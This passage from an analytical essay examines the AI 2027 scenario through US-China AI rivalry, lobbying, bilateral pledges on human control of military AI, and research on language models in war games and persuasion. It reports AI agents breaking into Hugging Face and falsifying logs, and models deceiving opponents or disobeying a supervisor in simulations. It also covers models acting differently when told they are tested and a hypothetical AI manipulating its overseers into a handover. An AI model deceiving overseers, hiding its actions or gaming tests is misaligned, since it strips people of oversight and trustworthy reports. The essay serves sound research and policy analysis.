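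Chinese robot makers depend on the United States for much of that control. Most major firms use Nvidia's products, including computer modules that fit inside a robot. MERICS notes that American export controls have not focused on such chips, but could do so as the chips become more powerful. Officials in Washington could therefore slow China's robot build-up. China has similar leverage over other countries because it controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. Each government has reason to reduce its dependence on the other.

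### Growth, ageing and rivalry

China has good reason to want robots because its workforce is shrinking and wages are rising. But about 17% of its young people are unemployed, and by some estimates robots could replace at least 70% of manufacturing jobs. Nearly 300 million migrant workers would be especially vulnerable because most have insecure jobs and little welfare support. MERICS doubts that Xi's government intends to build a welfare state. In AI 2027, generous payments keep displaced workers content. Without similar support, the Chinese public might resist automation more strongly than the scenario suggests.

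China's leaders want robots to make up for a shortage of workers, but also to raise productivity, keep whole industries inside the country and replace foreign parts. A government worried only about the shortage would probably move more cautiously. The other aims are partly competitive, but the competition is over exports and supply chains, as it was with electric cars. Around 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, and many are losing money in a price war with one another. This industry would probably not disappear if relations with the United States improved.

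Military use is another motive. China has long supported military robots and unmanned vehicles, and its policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to use civilian technology. Many robot makers try to avoid defence work, but MERICS expects that this may become harder. The government could also use robots to fill gaps in its surveillance system, a motive that doesn't depend on having a foreign enemy.

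The People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In his description, AI recommends and commanders decide, but he fears that without clear limits on which decisions people must keep, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Speed is valuable here mainly because the other side is also fast. A commander who expects an attack in minutes may feel unable to wait for someone to check a machine's plan, as a factory owner could.

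Rivalry therefore explains little about China's civilian robots but much more about military AI in both countries. American exemptions fall between the two. Companies would want faster permits and fewer rules whatever China did, but they have found that mentioning China helps them get both.

### Who promoted the race

Transformer argues that technology companies spread the story of an AI race because it served their interests. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale sells data and AI services to the Pentagon and won a $249 million contract in 2022. Wang, who later helped write the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, had also warned Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

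As early as 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

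More recently, companies have cited the race to argue against specific rules. In 2024 California considered a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. More data might well improve American models, but OpenAI would have wanted it even without a Chinese competitor.

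People have cited the race with China to argue for opposite policies on chip exports. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and Anthropic argued for tighter controls. Nvidia replied that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Money, ideology and personal connections therefore probably have a large influence on which policy a government adopts.

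People with a commercial interest in the warnings may still have been sincere, and some who gave them had nothing to sell. Jason Matheny, who helped establish Biden's export controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates have legitimate concerns, and discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported several of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy. The article makes a good case that companies promoted the story, but it can't show what officials would have done without that promotion.

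Transformer also doubts that China is in the race Americans describe. China's main AI strategy concerns the use of AI across industry and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity or the steam engine, which many countries can use at once, and they have not gathered the country's computing power into one project. The AI Futures Project likewise found that the merger of Chinese AI companies it had predicted did not happen.

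But the competition is real in other respects. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build human-level AI. Their companies invest far less than American ones, but Transformer itself points out that they have fewer chips and less capital, and American controls are meant to keep chips scarce. Their low spending may be due more to these limits than to a lack of ambition. Several prominent Chinese scientists also think that an AI must learn to act in the physical world before it can match people, which would make China's factories part of its AI research.

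VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief is enough to keep both countries competing, whatever their plans for superintelligence.

Most of the evidence fits a real economic and military rivalry that American companies have exaggerated into a race whose winner takes permanent control. Their description could become accurate if both governments act on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is writing a paper on the subject with a writer for Transformer, warns that it could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening of the US AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

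An AI in Agent-5's position could appeal to competition with China, as lobbyists already do. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research organisation New America, called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Futures Project claims that Agent-5 would need only a corporate lobbyist's skill. The lobbying of the past decade makes that claim more plausible, at least for permits and procurement.

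A person can believe in the race and still oppose a handover. In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, as VOA reported.

### An agreement about human control

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited the White House later that month, he urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The two governments then announced that they would continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted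 in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, except that the American one used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, including today's.

The governments have not yet worked out what the channel is for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be that an AI agent had gained unauthorised access to computers in the other country. In a similar incident, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Triolo added that each government would first need a system for making its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share.

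A working channel might have helped the American diplomats in the slowdown ending, when the Chinese took their warning about DeepCent-2 for a trick. Years of honest reports about smaller incidents could make such a warning easier to believe. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both sides trusted the same tests, they might have less to argue about, though a capable AI could still cheat on them.

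Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By his account, the two leaders have ruled out the step that the generals in AI 2027 take in 2028.

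This account calls for some caution because, according to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it contains nothing specific about weapons. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments put in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new agreement would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

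Bessent's wording would also leave AI a lot of freedom. He said that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. A single drone attack is hardly a major operation, and a general could start a major one and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. A person who approved everything an AI recommended would also count as involved. Agent-5 would have great influence even over an army that followed these rules, because it would supply the evidence people used to make decisions.

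Each side would also struggle to check whether the other was complying. American satellites could count Soviet missile launchers in 1961, but a drone that waits for a person's permission may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could change on the first day of a war. That gives each army a reason to prepare for the other to cheat.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its restrictions on chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. China threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next AI dialogue was due on 27 November. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

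### The White House accord

At home, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 it released an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose members include the Vice President and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

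On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met signatories of the AI accord to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those present as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Trump had in February told agencies to stop using. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. By the same date, each was to announce how it would check its models' alignment and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have independent board members review their compliance by then.

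Auditors could help against an AI like Agent-4 if they ran their own tests instead of relying on the company's AI. But the company hires them, so they may depend on it nearly as much as OpenBrain's own safety researchers did. Because the accord is voluntary, the company would also decide what to do if they found that a model was misaligned. In the race ending, OpenBrain's committee receives such a warning and keeps using Agent-4.

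## War games and persuasion experiments

In AI 2027, Agent-5 has to recommend an arms build-up and get generals to accept it. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately in existing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which are much weaker than Agent-5. Some put the models in charge of imaginary countries, and others measured how well the models change people's minds.

### Eight nations run by one model

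Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early and influential experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight copies of one language model each governed an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy wrote down its private reasoning and chose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations: peace, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. They ran ten games for each combination, 150 in all.

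GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally used nuclear weapons, even when the game began in peace. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per peaceful game, about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm took nuclear actions about 7% of the time. All these models are several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

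The arms build-up in these games bears more directly on AI 2027. Military capacity grew with every model and in every starting situation, although the nations could have disarmed and the rules gave them some political benefits for doing so. Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models equate military spending with security. If so, an AI adviser with no hidden aims might also have told the American generals to arm. But the researchers built rivalry into the game by giving some nations the goal of overturning the existing order and others the goal of preserving it, so the results can't show whether the models would have armed without a rival.

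The copies also armed against one another instead of making a pact like the one between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. This is weak evidence against such a pact, because the game had no human overseers for the copies to unite against.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a longer crisis and more opportunity to deceive. Each game had two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and each power was led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack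 on cities.

Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. The true figure may be lower, because he counted every move from a limited strike upwards, and two of the higher options only threaten cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a random accident, included to imitate miscommunication, turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

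The rules help explain this record. The side that chose the more escalatory move gained ground in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that conceded would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models didn't see the numerical value of each option, but they saw the results of earlier turns. They may have been aggressive partly because they understood the game.

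The models also deceived one another without being told to, though deception was an obvious option in a game that separated announcements from actions. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements about 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-stakes moves, but in the range from a nuclear test to a limited strike, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust at low stakes and exploiting it at high stakes. Agent-5 treats its overseers in a similar way, but they are on its own side, while Claude was deceiving an enemy on behalf of the state it had been told to lead.

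GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was so restrained that it lost to every other model it played. Its most extreme move in a typical game was to deploy tactical nuclear weapons closer to the front. In games with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it won six out of eight. The deadline games also described graver dangers, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story.

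One of those stories resembles Agent-5's warning about China. In it, Payne told the models that their intelligence agencies were highly confident the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. This put the models in the position of the generals who hear Agent-5's warning. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both reached all-out war in that story. A trusted warning with a deadline can evidently lead a model to escalate that far, but 21 games are too few to establish how often, and human generals may react differently.

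### Advice that depends on the question

A war game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a leader that chose a nuclear option in only 10% of turns would choose at least one in about four out of five games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked models for single recommendations in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Their team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, and Scale AI, the Pentagon contractor that had advertised the AI race in 2025.

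Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios for the benchmark, half of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Almost all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

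In some versions, the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear options more often. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the experiment doesn't show whether the models reacted to the danger or to the suggested response. In AI 2027, Agent-5 also presents a danger and a response together when it describes Chinese weapons and offers American ones.

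The advice was also unstable. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be strategically appropriate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, a difference that is harder to defend.

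A general who asked such a model only once might mistake a chance answer for a considered judgement. He could catch this by asking several times in different words. Asking repeatedly would help much less with Agent-5, because its copies can all tell the same lie.

### Models and human experts

Rivera and colleagues found little de-escalation in their simulations, and mention earlier research in which people playing similar games were usually more cautious. They suggest that the models may have learned from a scholarly literature that covers how wars escalate more than how they de-escalate. Nobody had tested that explanation when they proposed it.

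In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate the players' discussion or just to state what the team would do.

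When the models did simulate a discussion, the imaginary players hardly engaged with one another, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not make them behave like people with those backgrounds. This would matter to a government that wanted to replace human staff with simulated experts, because one model playing several officers may not reproduce the rival interests that made the armed services useful critics during the missile gap. The models in this study date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones may do better.

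Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of good advice, since experts can be badly wrong, as most were about the missile gap.

### Persuading people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint, later revised, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

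The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, because the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the proposals and were paid to research them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AIs moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
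|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI increased it by about 21 pence.

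AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up.

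That last result may be the most worrying one for AI 2027. An official who hears 37 claims about Chinese weapons in 15 minutes can't check many of them, and the false ones may sound just as convincing. Officials could copy the researchers' restriction by insisting on short written briefings and taking time to reply. The restriction removed the advantage of models from 2025 and 2026, but a superintelligence might still be more persuasive in fewer words.

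When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. Such fading would protect someone who has one conversation with an AI better than it would protect officials who consult Agent-5 every day. A decision to hand over weapons may also be hard to reverse, even after the adviser's influence has faded.

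Still, these were online volunteers talking to strangers about policies they would not have to act on. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), so expertise may offer officials a little protection. An officer also has colleagues, legal duties and a career to consider. But the generals already trust Agent-5 because it has been useful, whereas the AIs in the experiment had 14 minutes to earn trust.

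Shifting someone's opinion by 13 points is also far short of persuading them to take humans out of the loop. But it might be enough in a divided group, since two changed minds would have reversed the 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4. These findings make it easier to believe that Agent-5 would need only a lobbyist's skill at persuasion.

### Deference and tabletop exercises

Persuasion experiments measure whether an AI can change people's opinions, but officers who are busy or under pressure might follow its recommendation without forming an opinion. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who receive AI advice on complicated conflicts could come to rely on it and carry it out with little thought, which would leave the AI effectively in charge. They base this warning on research in other fields. Neither their war games nor the persuasion experiments tested it, because the games had no human decision-makers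 and no participant in the experiments had to approve a military plan.

In tabletop exercises, such as those behind AI 2027, people make the decisions. This can reveal reactions that a writer working alone would have missed. For example, players may use a loophole in an agreement or trust an AI for a reason the organisers hadn't considered. The exercises are less useful for estimating how often real officials would hand over power to AI.

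The design of a game can change what people do in it. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery (2021), who found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. One proposed explanation is that players who deal mostly with a computer feel the weight of their decisions less. Payne's rules influenced his models just as strongly. If the organiser of an AI exercise announces that China is two months behind and that any pause will lose the race, handing control to the AI may be the best move available, and players who did so would be showing that they understood the organiser's assumptions.

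The AI's role is especially hard to simulate. A human playing a superintelligence can be no more persuasive than that person already is, so the exercise may underestimate the danger. If the organiser corrects for this by ruling that the AI's arguments succeed, the handover results from the ruling rather than from the players being persuaded. Players also know that the exercise is about dangerous AI, which could make them more suspicious than real officials, or more willing to take risks because nobody will be hurt.

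Even a complete record of who handed over what would not show whether rivalry was the cause. To test that, organisers would have to run the same exercise with and without a Chinese competitor, assign players to the two versions at random, and count separately how often they gave the AI weapons, factories and exemptions from rules. If players gave up factories equally often with or without China, but gave up weapons mainly when China was present, the result would support the historical and economic evidence that rivalry matters more for handing over weapons than factories.

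### Testing for exaggeration

None of these experiments tests an AI that exaggerates a foreign threat to gain control. In the war games, the researchers write the threats a country faces and tell a model to lead it. A model that plays an aggressive leader may be following instructions, so its aggression is poor evidence that it has aims of its own. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers choose which position the AI defends.

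A study from 2025 comes somewhat closer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the study ran simulations with 12 models, in which models deceived without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. An AI that disobeys an order in a simulated crisis is unsafe, but it may be pursuing its assigned mission too stubbornly rather than trying to gain lasting power.

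A direct test would give a model accurate intelligence about a rival and ask it to brief an official who could grant it more authority. Researchers could then check the briefing against the evidence and see whether the model exaggerated more when a frightened official was likely to give it that authority. They would also need versions in which the extra authority went to someone else, because a model might overstate a threat out of caution or to please an official who already expected the worst.

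Even a well-designed test could mislead if the model recognised it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Half of the time, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start.

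That sentence lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7, and ratings fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian casualties had the most influence on 12, mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin stresses that this does not show deception. The models may have treated the sentence as a hint about which considerations to favour, much as a person might answer an ethics exam differently from a question about strategy.

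Even if the models did not intend to mislead, an official who saw only their answers to the openly labelled test would have thought them much more reluctant to start a war than they were without the label. Chupilkin recommends comparing obvious tests with less obvious ones. With present models, researchers can do this partly by leaving out the sentence that labels the test, but Agent-5 would probably recognise a test from much subtler signs.
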